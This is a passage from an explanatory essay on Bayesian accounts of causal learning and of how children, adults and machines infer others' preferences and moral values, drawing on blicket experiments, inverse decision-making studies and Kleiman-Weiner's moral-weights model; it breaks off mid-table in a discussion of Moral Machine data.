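The adults' answers resemble the bottom row of the earlier calculation, where a learner who gave the conjunctive rule a prior of 1% still doubts that D is a blicket after training. When Lucas and colleagues fitted the full model to each group, the adults' prior for b had a mean close to 0.2 and a variance of 0.05. The children's had a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.9, which allowed for both rules. On this account, adults have learned from years of experience with light switches and infections that one cause is usually enough, so they understand ordinary systems quickly but are slow to understand a conjunctive one.

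Nobody measured the participants' earlier experience, though, and preschoolers differ from undergraduates in many other ways. Lucas and colleagues point out that the children may have had the same priors as the undergraduates but been more willing to try less probable hypotheses before settling on one. The two explanations make almost identical predictions in this task, and Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas (2015) treat both as possible in *When Younger Learners Can Be Better*. The difference does not seem limited to children at university preschools. In *When children are better learners than adults are*, Gopnik (2017) reports the same pattern among children in Peru and in Head Start, a US programme for low-income families, in Oakland.

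### The blessing of abstraction

The adults' prior about rules could have built up over decades, but some causal knowledge appears so early that many psychologists have assumed it is innate. One example is the idea that intervening on a system, or acting on it from outside, reveals what causes what. When someone flips a switch, nothing else in the circuit causes the flip, so whatever changes afterwards is probably its effect.

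In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) simulated how quickly an ideal Bayesian learner could acquire this idea. They wrote down eleven possible laws, some correct and some wrong, such as a law that every variable is directly connected to every other. Combinations of up to five laws gave 691 theories, which the learner treated as equally likely at the start. It then received data from 50 systems of four variables each, and had to infer both the general theory and the causal links in each system at the same time.

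In most runs, the learner identified the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about 60 observations per system, it learned the links as well as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. Goodman and colleagues named this effect the blessing of abstraction. Thirty observations of each system give the learner 1,500 that bear on the general laws but only 30 that bear directly on any one system's links.

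The advantage depends on having many systems. With the same total number of observations, learning was very slow when they came from five systems and fast when they came from 500. The learner also needed a cue to which variables were interventions, such as an infant's feeling of having moved something itself. Without any cue, learning was extremely slow, but a cue that marked half of the interventions was nearly as good as one that marked them all. The employee in the print shop would need a similar cue, perhaps a sign of whether an owner had chosen freely or her family had decided for her.

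The simulation also made learning easier by including the correct theory among the 691 and drawing the data from it. The researchers had not yet studied how noise interacts with the variety of evidence. Gershman found that wide variation between cases can also slow abstract learning. No children took part in the simulation, so it shows only that early causal knowledge need not be innate. Goodman and colleagues cite experiments in which children of 18 or even 24 months still lacked parts of the adult understanding of causes, which would leave time to learn them.

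### Fitting the model to the answers

In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis expanded on the complaint that a Bayesian modeller can fit almost any result by picking the right prior. They argued that researchers can also adjust likelihoods and utilities, and that simpler theories usually predict the data just as well. *Post hoc rationalism in science* extends the complaint to any theory used to declare people's judgments rational once the results are known.

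A common mistake about medicines shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 of 100 patients who took a drug recovered, as did 16 of 20 who did not take it. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, yet the average person concludes that the drug works. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a Bayesian explanation that Gershman and Cikara proposed in 2023 for such mistakes. Someone who expects a low recovery rate will raise their estimate more for the larger group, because it provides more evidence. If their prior is equivalent to having already seen five of ten patients recover in each group, their estimates are 77% with the drug and 70% without it. If it is equivalent to having seen nine of ten recover, the estimates are 81% and 83%, and the drug looks slightly harmful. A modeller who could choose the prior after seeing people's answers could therefore have explained the opposite mistake just as easily.

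The remedy is to measure priors separately. Yeung and Griffiths did this in 2015 with a procedure in which people's answers in one round determine the data for the next. Over many rounds, the answers drift towards people's priors. Ambuehl and colleagues report that the measured priors favoured causes that almost always produce their effect, as an influential earlier model had assumed, but did not show the competition between main and background causes that the model also assumed.

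The blicket model does fairly well by this standard. Lucas and Griffiths chose its prior after seeing the data, but they used the same two numbers to predict 18 average ratings across the experiments, and the predicted reversal of D and E holds for a wide range of priors. They also tried a rival hierarchical model, with a prior that other researchers had proposed. It had about twice the error and failed to predict that people would infer that two blickets were needed. Holyoak and Lu (2011), in *What the Bayesian framework has contributed to understanding cognition*, argue that comparisons between rival Bayesian models have driven much of the progress in research on causal learning. The separate priors for children and adults are less impressive. The adults' prior predicted the children's answers very badly, with an error of 6.12, and fitting a new prior reduced the error to 0.15. The model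 can therefore describe the difference between the groups, but the evidence for that difference comes from their answers.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis complained in 2013 that researchers also vary the rule that turns beliefs into answers and concentrate on tasks in which people look rational. The first complaint has little force against the blicket study, because its model of individual students assumes that each draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability. The average of many such draws is the same posterior probability that the study compares with the average rating.

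The choice of tasks matters more. In one experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues review, people who could intervene on a three-variable system picked the correct causal diagram out of two 87% of the time. In another, people watched a three-variable system for 50 trials and did no better than chance at picking the correct diagram out of five. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that people can learn causal structure, though perhaps more slowly and less accurately than an ideal learner. People do best when they can intervene, when they have strong expectations about the subject, and when the system is reliable and each effect has few causes. Most blicket tasks are small and reliable, so they test people under conditions where they tend to do well. Someone who watches a shop owner make a few hires can't intervene and has many possible motives to consider, which is closer to the conditions in which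 people fail.

### What happens in the mind

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment*, object that much Bayesian research relies on rational principles alone to explain behaviour and, like behaviourism, leaves out psychological processes. They want models that combine rational analysis with an account of mechanism. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, reply that researchers in the field already study algorithms, representations and neural circuits. Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, accepts the need to describe a mechanism and proposes that Bayesian inference is one of the ways children learn causal models.

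People are unlikely to learn causal structure by exact inference, because the number of possible structures quickly becomes too large to compare them all. Four variables can form 543 causal structures without loops, and five can form 29,281. Sampling algorithms approximate exact inference by considering hypotheses one at a time. The best-known family, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from one hypothesis, repeatedly proposes a small change, and tends to accept the change if the new hypothesis is plausible and fits the data. In the long run, it spends time on each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability.

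In 2017, Bramley and colleagues proposed a version for causal learning called Neurath's Ship, after the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one beam at a time. The learner keeps a single causal diagram, reconsiders a few of its links after each observation, and gradually forgets old evidence. Ambuehl and colleagues note that, like people, it rarely makes large changes to its diagram and gives recent evidence too much weight. An exact Bayesian learner would weigh old and new evidence equally.

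Sampling partly provides the account of process that Jones and Love asked for. It also gives modellers more to adjust, such as the number of links a learner reconsiders and the rate of forgetting, so the complaint about flexible models applies again. Some habits look more like shortcuts than approximations. When A causes B and B causes C, people often add a direct link from A to C that does not exist. In another experiment in the survey, participants knew that either of two models might be correct, but when they had to work out the models' predictions themselves, they used only the more likely model.

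### The claim that value inference depends on

The dispute involves three claims that need different evidence: that people's answers match a Bayesian model, that their minds do something like Bayesian calculations, and that Bayesian inference is a good way to learn. The experiments suggest that people's answers match the model in small, reliable systems, but much less closely in noisy systems that people can only watch. Whether their minds do such calculations is unsettled. Ambuehl and colleagues consider Bayesian learning a good "as-if" model, meaning that people often behave as though they learned this way, whether or not they do.

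A machine that infers values relies on the claim that Bayesian inference is good inference, which does not depend on human psychology. If the prior and the likelihood describe the world correctly, no other use of the same data gives better predictions on average. A hierarchical prior could therefore help a machine even if no human used one, and a perfect match with human answers would not make the prior good, because human answers can be wrong. For example, the same statistics that make a useless drug look effective also lead people to think that a minority group has a higher crime rate than everyone else when the rates are equal.

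How people actually learn still matters for inferring their values, because their choices depend on their beliefs. A business owner may hire relatives because she has wrongly concluded from two bad experiences that strangers steal. A machine that assumed she learned as an ideal Bayesian would mistake her hiring for devotion to her family.

The condition about the prior is also demanding. Goodman and colleagues' simulated learner found the correct theory because its list of possible theories included it, and nobody can write such a list for human values with the same confidence. A learner can also be slow to accept a theory that is on its list. In the blicket calculation, a learner who gave the conjunctive rule a prior of one in 10,000 would still give it a probability below 1% after the training and the test. A machine that had learned its prior from millions of typical people could be just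 as slow to recognise someone with unusual values. That caution is appropriate if such people are as rare as the prior implies, but if they are just missing from the data, more data of the same kind will make the machine even slower.

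## How children and adults infer what others want

Inferring what someone wants is a kind of causal learning, because the want is a hidden cause of the choice. The employee in the print shop cannot intervene on what the owner wants, but he can look at whom she turned down. Experiments suggest that even small children use this kind of evidence.

### Preferences as weights on features

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, proposed that children infer preferences much as economists estimate demand. Their model, the mixed multinomial logit, comes from economics, where researchers have used it to study which cars, telephone services and refrigerators people choose. It describes each option by its features, such as being red or being a food. A person has a weight for each feature, positive for liking and negative for disliking, and the utility of an option is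 the sum of the weights of its features:

U(option) = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Here f is 1 if the option has the feature and 0 otherwise. The person chooses among the options by a softmax rule. The observer starts with a normal prior over the weights, centred on zero, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice.

Because the weights belong to features, evidence about one object carries over to others that share its features. The model also assumes that preferences are stable and vary in strength. It often has only one adjustable number, the variance of the prior, which limits the patterns of answers it can fit. Economists usually estimate the spread of weights across customers from the data, which makes the model hierarchical. Lucas and colleagues fix the spread in advance for most of their tests, so those tests concern how children interpret choices rather than how they learn what people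 in general are like.

### Choices against the odds

In 2010, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet that looked into a box of toys and took out five red discs. Some children saw a box that held only red discs, while others saw one in which 50% or 82% of the toys were blue flowers. The experimenter then put out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder and asked which one Squirrel liked. Each child did the task twice, with different toys.

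A simplified calculation shows why the contents of the box matter. Suppose Squirrel is either indifferent or gets 3 more units of utility from a disc than from a flower, and each toy in the box counts as an option:

| Red discs in the box | Chance that an indifferent puppet takes five discs | Evidence for the liking | Children's choices of the disc, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Certain | 1 to 1 | 0.96 |
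| 50% | 1 in 32 | 25 to 1 | 1.29 |
| 18% | 1 in 5,300 | 1,900 to 1 | 1.67 |

Children guessing at random would have chosen the disc 0.67 times on average. Those who saw only discs chose it slightly more often, although the difference could be due to chance. Lucas and colleagues suggest that these children thought the puppet, Squirrel, could have left the box alone, and the model fits better when it includes this option. If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when children know that Squirrel has to take something.

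Kushnir and colleagues thought that children make a yes-or-no judgment about whether someone likes a thing. A later experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that children also judge how much. Thirty-one children aged 44 to 63 months watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet chose B more often, 86% of the children said that it preferred A. The model predicts this because many choices can show that a preference exists, but only consistent choices show that it is strong. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) points out that a fast decision also suggests a strong preference, while the choice itself shows which option someone prefers but little about how strongly.

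Children also use shared tastes to judge whether they will like what someone else likes. Fawcett and Markson (2010) showed two-year-olds two adults who each liked their own toys and disliked the other's. One adult always had the more interesting toys. Each adult then looked at a new object that the child could not see and, in one condition, called it her favourite. Children who had shared an adult's taste in toys were more likely to trust that taste for new toys than for new foods. The model reproduces this by giving each object some features specific to its category and others that cut across categories. The children's choices were more extreme than the model predicted, possibly because they expected anyone to like the interesting toys. A prior centred above zero for those toys could represent this expectation, but Lucas and colleagues did not want to add another parameter.

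### Learning that tastes differ

To infer what someone wants from their choices, a child must first understand that other people's tastes can differ from their own. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested this with crackers, which most children liked, and raw broccoli, which most did not. An adult tasted both, showed pleasure at one and disgust at the other, then asked the child for some. When the adult had liked the broccoli, only 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers were broccoli, compared with 69% of the 18-month-olds'. When the adult had liked the crackers, both ages offered crackers about three-quarters of the time. The 12.5% is one child out of eight, so it is imprecise, but the difference between the ages is large.

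Lucas and colleagues explain the change as a choice between a simpler theory, in which everybody has the same tastes, and a more flexible one, in which each person has their own. The flexible theory can fit more patterns, so it gives each pattern a lower probability. If a child's family has similar tastes, the simpler theory explains a few choices well enough, and small differences look like noise. As the child sees more choices, the differences become too regular to be noise.

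Suppose a child chooses crackers over broccoli 80% of the time and a parent does so 60% of the time. Under one theory, they share a single rate of choosing crackers; under the other, each has a separate rate. Both theories start with every possible rate equally likely. After ten choices by each person, the evidence favours a shared taste by 1.4 to 1. It favours separate tastes by 2.4 to 1 after 50 choices each, and by 19 to 1 after 100 each. A child who began 90% sure that everyone had the same tastes would give separate tastes a 21% chance after 50 choices each and a 68% chance after 100.

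This is a learned belief about how much people differ, and it works much like α in the marble model. If everyone shares the same tastes, each person is like a bag with the same mix as the whole stack, and the child's own choices are good evidence of what a stranger wants. If people differ, the stranger's own choice of broccoli should count for more.

The simulation by Lucas and colleagues used choices by a child, a parent and a sibling, with ten times as many from the child. It came closer to the experimental results when the simple theory had a prior of 0.9. However, the researchers chose the family's tastes, and nobody had recorded what the children in the experiment had seen at home. Ma and Xu (2011) provide more direct evidence from 16-month-olds, whose age falls between those of the two groups. When an adult picked a boring toy six times from a collection of mostly exciting ones, the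 infants later offered the adult a boring toy in 44% of cases, compared with 9% when only boring toys had been available. These infants could take account of an unusual taste if the evidence was strong enough. A stronger test would be to show younger infants many disagreements and see whether they pass the broccoli task early, as the model predicts.

### From groups to individuals

Once people expect tastes to differ, they can use group membership to help predict a stranger's preferences. Vélez and Gweon (2020), in *Preschoolers use minimal statistical information about social groups to infer the preferences*, tested 262 adults and 97 four- and five-year-olds. Participants saw four cartoon creatures from a red team and four from a blue team each pick one of two invented fruits. They then met a new creature and guessed its favourite fruit from its team, or its team from its favourite fruit.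 Most children and nearly all adults could infer the team from the fruit, although earlier studies had found children reluctant to make this kind of inference.

The researchers compared the guesses with a Bayesian model that learns about each team separately. If k of a team's n members chose a fruit, the model gives a new member a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) of liking it. For a unanimous team of four this is 83%, whatever the other team likes. The marble model would let the second team matter, because a divided team is evidence that teams in general are mixed. The last column below shows its prediction if the fruits are equally popular overall and the learner starts out undecided between an α of 0.1 and an α of 10:

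| The other team | Adults | Children | Separate teams | Marble model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the other fruit | 90% | 88% | 83% | 97% |
| Evenly divided | 83% | 53% | 83% | 73% |

The figures are the shares of participants who expected the new creature to like its own team's fruit. The adults' answers fit the separate-teams model better than the children's did, but this does not mean the adults reasoned better. The children's answers changed in the direction that a hierarchical learner's would, and Vélez and Gweon suggest that the children were learning an overhypothesis about how groups form. The adults may have assumed that the team colours mattered because the experimenter mentioned them.

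The evidence about the children is weak, however, because each percentage comes from only 15 to 17 children. In a second experiment, 300 adults were more confident when the creature's own team was larger, and the size of the other team had no reliable effect. Preliminary results from 32 children suggest that they generalised more when the divided team had only two members. The paper reports that 30 of them generalised, but its confidence interval fits 24. Even 24 would be 75%, up from 53% in the first experiment, while the marble calculation rises only from 73% to 75%. Either the children gave the other team more weight than this model does, or the first result was low by chance.

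Adults use what they know about groups when it affects their own decisions. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, studied how people choose whom to copy. A vegan in an unfamiliar restaurant, for instance, should not copy a keen meat-eater who knows the menu. Their hierarchical model infers hidden groups of people with similar preferences and uses visible cues to predict which group a stranger belongs to. It predicted whom participants chose to copy, which a range of simpler rules could not do.

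### Ranking 47 choices

Lucas and colleagues had tested their model on children's inferences from only 11 different choices. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) put essentially the same model through a harder test with 85 undergraduates. Each student received 47 cards, each showing the bags of candy someone could have chosen and the bag they took, which always included candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. Other students did the same with sets of electric shocks, ranking the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X.

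Inverse decision-making means working backwards from a choice to the preferences that would have produced it. Taking X alone over A, B, C and D is strong evidence of a liking for X. Taking a bag of X, A, B and C over a bag with only D is weak evidence, since almost anyone would prefer four candies to one. Jern and colleagues tried two versions of the model, one that ranked the choices by the expected utility of X and one that ranked them by the probability that X was the favourite. They compared both with rivals that each used only part of Bayes' rule. The table gives the correlations with the students' average rankings:

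| Model | Candy | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X is the favourite | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood of the choice if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How surprising the choice is overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A model that uses only the likelihood ranks the evidence backward. Someone whose favourite is X is more likely to take X when the only alternative is A than when both A and B are available, so the model counts the easier choice as stronger evidence. A model that uses only surprise fails when all four bags contain X, because a random chooser would take any particular bag only a quarter of the time, yet the choice is no evidence of a preference for X.

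Older theories in social psychology explained such judgments with rules about visible features of a choice, such as how many things the person gave up. Jern and colleagues built a rival model from ten of these features. They used some of the cards to estimate how much each feature mattered and tested the model on others, where its average correlation was 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks. A version that penalised complexity reached 0.85 and 0.88. The inverse model, which they did not fit to the rankings, scored 0.98 and 0.90 on the same cards.

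The inverse model's advantage is clear for candy but small for shocks. For 21 of the 39 students in the shock analysis, a single feature predicted the rankings better than the inverse model did, and the best feature differed from student to student. People may reason differently about choices between bad options. This could matter for inferring values, because many hard choices are between harms.

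Two further experiments examined the model's assumptions. In one, 160 people compared pairs of choices, including a pair where two of the older rules conflicted. Lee took a bag with X and A and gave up four other candies, while Rachel took X alone and gave up two. One rule implies that Lee likes X more because he gave up more, and the other implies that Rachel does because she had fewer other reasons for her choice. The inverse model predicts that Rachel likes X slightly more, and participants agreed. In the other experiment, 30 people treated a repeated choice as stronger evidence of a preference than a single one. Repetition would add nothing if they expected everyone to always pick the best option, so they seem to have expected some randomness, as in softmax choice.

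### Preferences with internal structure

Adding up separate weights fails when the value of one thing depends on another. A third bicycle wheel is worth little to someone with one frame, however much they wanted the first two. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, tested whether people allow for this, using three standard utility functions from economics. A and B are the amounts of two goods, and α here is a number between 0 and 1 that sets their relative importance. The last column compares two holidays when α is 0.5:

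| Relationship | Utility | 5 beach days and 5 cruise days, against 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, such as two brands of cherry soda | α × A + (1 − α) × B | 5 against 5 |
| Complements, such as frames and wheels | The smaller of α × A and (1 − α) × B | 2.5 against 1 |
| Cobb–Douglas, where a mixture is best but more of either helps | A^α × B^(1 − α) | 5 against 4 |

The researchers gave 480 adults brief stories in which someone chose between two bundles of goods and then faced a new choice. The same numbers appeared in stories about different goods, so any difference in the answers had to come from how people thought the goods worked together. In all four stories about substitutes and three of the four about complements, the matching utility function fitted the answers best. People did not clearly separate the Cobb–Douglas stories from those about substitutes.

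Simple rules, such as picking the bundle with more of the preferred good or matching the ratio in the earlier choice, did about as well as the utility functions. In one story about complements, the ratio rule correlated with the answers at 0.94, compared with 0.86 for the utility function. The utility functions better captured how strongly people favoured one bundle over another. Bergen and colleagues told their model which function applied in each story, so they did not test whether people can learn the structure of someone's preferences from choices alone.

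Values can have this kind of structure too. If the print shop owner values skill only in people she trusts, trust and skill are complements. She could then care a lot about skill and still choose the less skilled cousin, if she doesn't trust the stranger enough for the stranger's skill to matter to her.

### How much people care about each other

In almost all of these experiments, the preferences were tastes for things like toys, food and holidays. In most, the preferences were invented and belonged to puppets or to fictional people on cards. Such experiments can show whether people's inferences match a model, but not whether the inferences are correct. *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences* did test accuracy and found that people could predict others' next choices reasonably well from their earlier ones. But a correct prediction does not prove that the observer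 inferred the right motive.

To check inferences about motives, researchers need to know what the motives are. Stanley and colleagues, whose simulations of altruism appeared earlier, had 83 people watch four artificial agents divide payoffs and predict what each would do next. One agent gave equal weight to both players' payoffs and one ignored the other player's. A third gave the other player's payoff a negative weight, and the fourth gave a negative weight to its own. The researchers' Utility Bayesian Model represents an observer's beliefs as probabilities over a grid of possible weights and updates them after each choice. They scored it against other models of the participants' predictions, with a lower score meaning a better fit:

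| Model of the observer | Score |
|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 |
| Best of over 15,000 models with a few fixed types of person | About 8,470 |
| Keeps its initial beliefs and never learns | 10,684 |
| Uses only the last choice | 12,058 |
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |
| Starts with the true mix of the four agents | 17,381 |

Participants seem to have placed the agents on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into a few types. The model that started with the true mix of agents did worst, so people did not begin by expecting these four agents in these proportions. The comparison does not prove that people are Bayesian, because other models can also combine memory with new evidence. The scores measure how well each model predicted the participants, not how well the participants understood the agents, so a participant's wrong predictions would still have improved a model's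 score if the model had predicted them.

In a second experiment, 73 students took turns dividing payoffs with one another and predicting one another's choices. The researchers used the data to compare 526 utility functions, which they built by switching 17 features on or off. The best one has seven parameters:

U = s × (own gain)^γ₁ + a × (other's gain)^γ₂ − e × (amount behind)^γ₃ − g × (amount ahead)^γ₃

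The gains are relative to the other option. The weights represent self-interest (s), altruism (a), envy (e) and guilt (g), and the exponents let large amounts count more or less than proportionally. None of the six standard functions from earlier research ranked higher than 255th. The researchers searched with a static version of the model, so the result shows which function best describes people's choices and predictions, not how they learn. One function may not suit everyone, since when the researchers allowed two, the second fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the top-ranked function did.

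Since the same students both chose and predicted, their initial expectations can be compared with how people in the group actually behaved:

| Average weight | In students' choices | In their initial expectations of others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The students were right that self-interest dominates, but they expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, whereas the choosers minded being ahead more. The students' weights are estimates. When the researchers simulated choosers with known parameters, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.86 for altruism and 0.60 for guilt, but below 0.4 for two of the exponents. The group averages for guilt and altruism were more reliable than the estimates for individuals.

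Stanley and colleagues also report that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This figure is the average of 30 students' ratios, so a few people with very little altruism can raise it. In the same group, self-interest made up 76% of the combined weight on average, a ratio of about three to one. A third of choosers put a negative weight on the other player's payoff. Some may have been spiteful, but the students knew they might meet again, so others may have been punishing or competing for strategic reasons.

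It is unclear where the mistaken expectations came from. People may use their own preferences as a prior for everyone else's, and Orhun and Urminsky (2013) found evidence of this in judgments about voters. Stanley and colleagues found no reliable link between a student's own weights and the weights they expected in others, although noisy estimates could have hidden a moderate one. A machine that adopted the students' expectations as its prior would start with the wrong assumption that envy matters more to them than guilt, and would need to observe enough of their choices to learn the reverse.

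## Inferring the weights people give to moral principles

In the money-dividing experiments, a single weight for altruism applied to every other player. That is too simple for the print shop owner, who cares more about some people than others. Estimating a separate weight for each person she knows would bring back the problem with flat priors, because evidence about how much she cares about her cousin would not help estimate how much she cares about her nephew.

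Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed that people learn how much others care about general principles, such as helping family, and use this to predict how they will treat particular people. Their model also covers the separate process by which learners come to hold moral values of their own.

### From principles to people

The model represents how well off a person is with a single number, their welfare. A purely selfish person's utility is just their own welfare. Anyone else's also includes the welfare of other people:

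U = w_self × (own welfare) + (1 − w_self) × Σ cⱼ × (welfare of person j)

Here w_self is the weight the person gives to themselves, cⱼ is their concern for person j, and the sum runs over everybody else. Concern depends on which of the model's principles apply to j:

| Principle | Whom it covers | How the learner knows |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The person choosing | Observes it |
| Kin | Relatives | Observes it |
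| In-group | People who share a group that matters in the culture, such as a religion or nationality | Observes it |
| All people | Everyone else | Observes it |
| Direct reciprocity | Particular friends and neighbours who help each other | Infers it from behaviour |
| Indirect reciprocity | Members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends | Infers it from behaviour |

Each principle has a weight, and the six weights add up to 1. Concern for person j is then

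cⱼ = aⱼ + Σ wₚ × fₚ(j)

where wₚ is the weight on principle p, and fₚ(j) is 1 if the principle covers j and 0 if it does not. The term aⱼ is an attachment to j in particular, such as love or hatred, that the principles don't explain.

Suppose the owner's weights are 0.4 for self, 0.4 for kin and 0.2 for all people, and she has no special attachments. The cousin counts both as kin and as a person, so her concern for the cousin is 0.6. Her concern for a stranger is 0.2. She has some overtime to give out, which would be worth 2 units of welfare to the cousin or 3 to a stranger who needs the money more. Her own welfare is the same either way, so the utilities are

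Cousin: (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 × 2 = 0.72

Stranger: (1 − 0.4) × 0.2 × 3 = 0.36

The difference is 0.36. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turn utilities into choice probabilities with the softmax rule and set β to 5 in their simulations. The chance that she helps the cousin is then 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.36)), or about 86%.

If another cousin moves to town, the model predicts that the owner would favour this cousin too, with the same 86% probability, although nobody has seen the two of them interact. The observer only needs to know that they are related. The same goes for the nephew. An observer who uses principles needs only six weights, provided they also know or can infer who is related to whom and who cooperates with whom. Otherwise, they would need a separate number for each person the owner might affect, which means 9,999 numbers in a town of 10,000.

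This prediction is right only if the owner's concern comes from the kin principle. Another owner might put a weight of 0.4 on self, 0.6 on all people and nothing on kin, but have an attachment of 0.6 to this one cousin. She would also give the cousin the overtime 86% of the time. But in the same choice between the new cousin and a stranger, she would pick the new cousin only 14% of the time. An observer has to see how an owner treats at least one other relative to tell the two owners apart.

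### Different choices, the same weights

Because the weights apply to every decision, an observer can combine evidence from choices that look nothing alike. The table compares the family-minded owner from the first example with an impartial one, who gives 0.4 to self and 0.6 to all people and has no attachments:

| What the owner does | Chance if family-minded | Chance if impartial | Evidence for family-minded |
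|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 2 units to a cousin instead of 3 to a stranger | 86% | 14% | 6 to 1 |
| Refuses to give up 1 unit so that a stranger can gain 2 | 69% | 17% | 4 to 1 |
| Gives up 1 unit so that a cousin can gain 2 | 83% | 83% | 1 to 1 |

The first two choices together favour the family-minded weights by about 25 to 1. The third shows the most obvious devotion, but it does not help distinguish the two hypotheses, because the impartial owner would do the same for anyone. To learn whether someone favours family, an observer has to see how they treat people outside it.

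The modellers choose the principles, and the learner estimates only their weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that their list has no principle for rewarding people in proportion to merit or effort. If an owner always hired the best applicant, the learner could explain her choices only by her ties to the people she hired. They also point out that the right weights can depend on the situation. Most people accept that parents put their own child first, but not while chaperoning a school trip. Similarly, an owner devoted to her relatives at home may think it wrong to favour them at work.

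They see a trade-off in how much structure to build into a learner. One with too little, such as a learner that estimates concern person by person, learns slowly and generalises badly, while one with too much may be unable to represent people's actual values. Adding up weights also assumes that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. Some people, however, treat certain acts as forbidden whatever the benefits, and a rule describes this better than a weight.

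### Group norms as priors

The hierarchical part of the model concerns how weights vary between people. Each group has an average weight for each principle, its group norm, and each member's weights come from a normal distribution centred on that norm:

Wᵢ ~ Normal(W_norm, Σ)

Wᵢ is the list of person i's weights, W_norm is the list of the group's average weights, and Σ describes how much members' weights differ. The model then rescales each person's weights so that they are positive and add up to 1.

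The learner has to infer the norm along with the members' weights. If owners in the print shop's town give kin a weight of 0.4 on average, the employee should expect about that from an owner who has just opened a shop there, and revise the estimate as the new owner makes decisions. An owner with unusual values will at first seem more typical than she is.

A culture's norms about moral principles make a better prior for a member's values than norms about particular people would. Members of a culture may all care a great deal about their own siblings and very little about each other's. They would then disagree about how much any particular person matters, even though they agree about the importance of family.

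The marble model learns both the average colour mix of the stack and how much individual bags differ from it, but the moral model learns only the average. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fixed Σ in advance, with a variance of 1 for every principle and no correlations between principles. Their learner cannot discover that one group largely agrees about family while another is divided, although this should affect how much it relies on the norm when inferring a new member's weights. They mention learning the variance as a possible extension and describe the normal distribution as a provisional choice.

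### A simulated society

To test the inference, the researchers simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups of ten. Each agent had one relative. In some decisions, an agent could accept a loss to give another agent a larger benefit. In others, it chose which of two agents would receive something. The amounts were different each time, so the learner never saw the same decision twice. The learner mostly saw its own relatives and group, as a child would.

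The researchers looked at the learner's estimates after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. The learner quickly inferred the weights of its relatives and of its group, and which agents belonged to the cooperative community. It inferred the direct ties between pairs of agents more slowly and with more mistakes, because there were few of them and each involved only two agents. Its estimates also remained very uncertain for the weights of the other group, whose members it had rarely seen make choices.

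The test used data the model itself generated. The simulated agents chose according to the same principles and softmax rule that the learner assumed when interpreting their choices. The results therefore show that a learner can recover the weights when its assumptions are correct, but they provide no evidence that people have such weights or infer them in this way. Kleiman-Weiner's doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018), includes behavioural experiments on fairness and on judging intentions, but its chapter on moral weights contains only simulations.

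The agents' values were also easier to infer than people's are. The amounts at stake averaged about 10 units, and with β = 5, an agent facing stakes of that size rarely chooses the option it values less. An owner with the weights in the first example would pick her cousin 99.8% of the time when choosing between 10 units for the cousin and 20 for a stranger. The researchers also did not compare their learner with one that had no group norms, so we cannot tell from the simulation how much the norms helped.

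The learner is uncertain about the other group because the model gives each group its own norm and doesn't link the two, so observing one group doesn't change what the learner expects of the other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest adding a level above the norms, which might represent an expectation that all groups value kin but differ in how much they favour their own members. The extra level would have helped in this simulation because the two groups had similar values. If their values had differed, a learner that had mostly seen its own group would have started by wrongly assuming that outsiders shared its group's values.

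### Judgments from the Moral Machine

A year later, in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Richard Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and five colleagues tested a version of the model on people's judgments. These came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one scenario, the car can carry on and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a child and two adults. Each session has 13 scenarios. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people.

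The scenarios use 20 characters. Kim and colleagues described these, along with details such as whether pedestrians were crossing on red, using 18 more abstract features, including being old, being female and being a doctor. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the respondent's weights for the survivors' features, and choices again follow the softmax rule. As before, each person's weights come from a normal distribution around a group norm, but this time Kim and colleagues also inferred how much people varied and which weights were correlated, as those for infants and pregnant women probably are. In an illustration with 99 respondents from Denmark, they inferred a Danish norm and clear differences between individuals.

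The main test used 10,000 respondents and 130,000 decisions. The researchers drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to the first eight judgments from each person and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

| Model | Weights apply to | Separate weights for each person | Learns from other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | Characters | No | Yes |
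| Second benchmark | Abstract features | No | Yes |
| Third benchmark | Abstract features | Yes | No |
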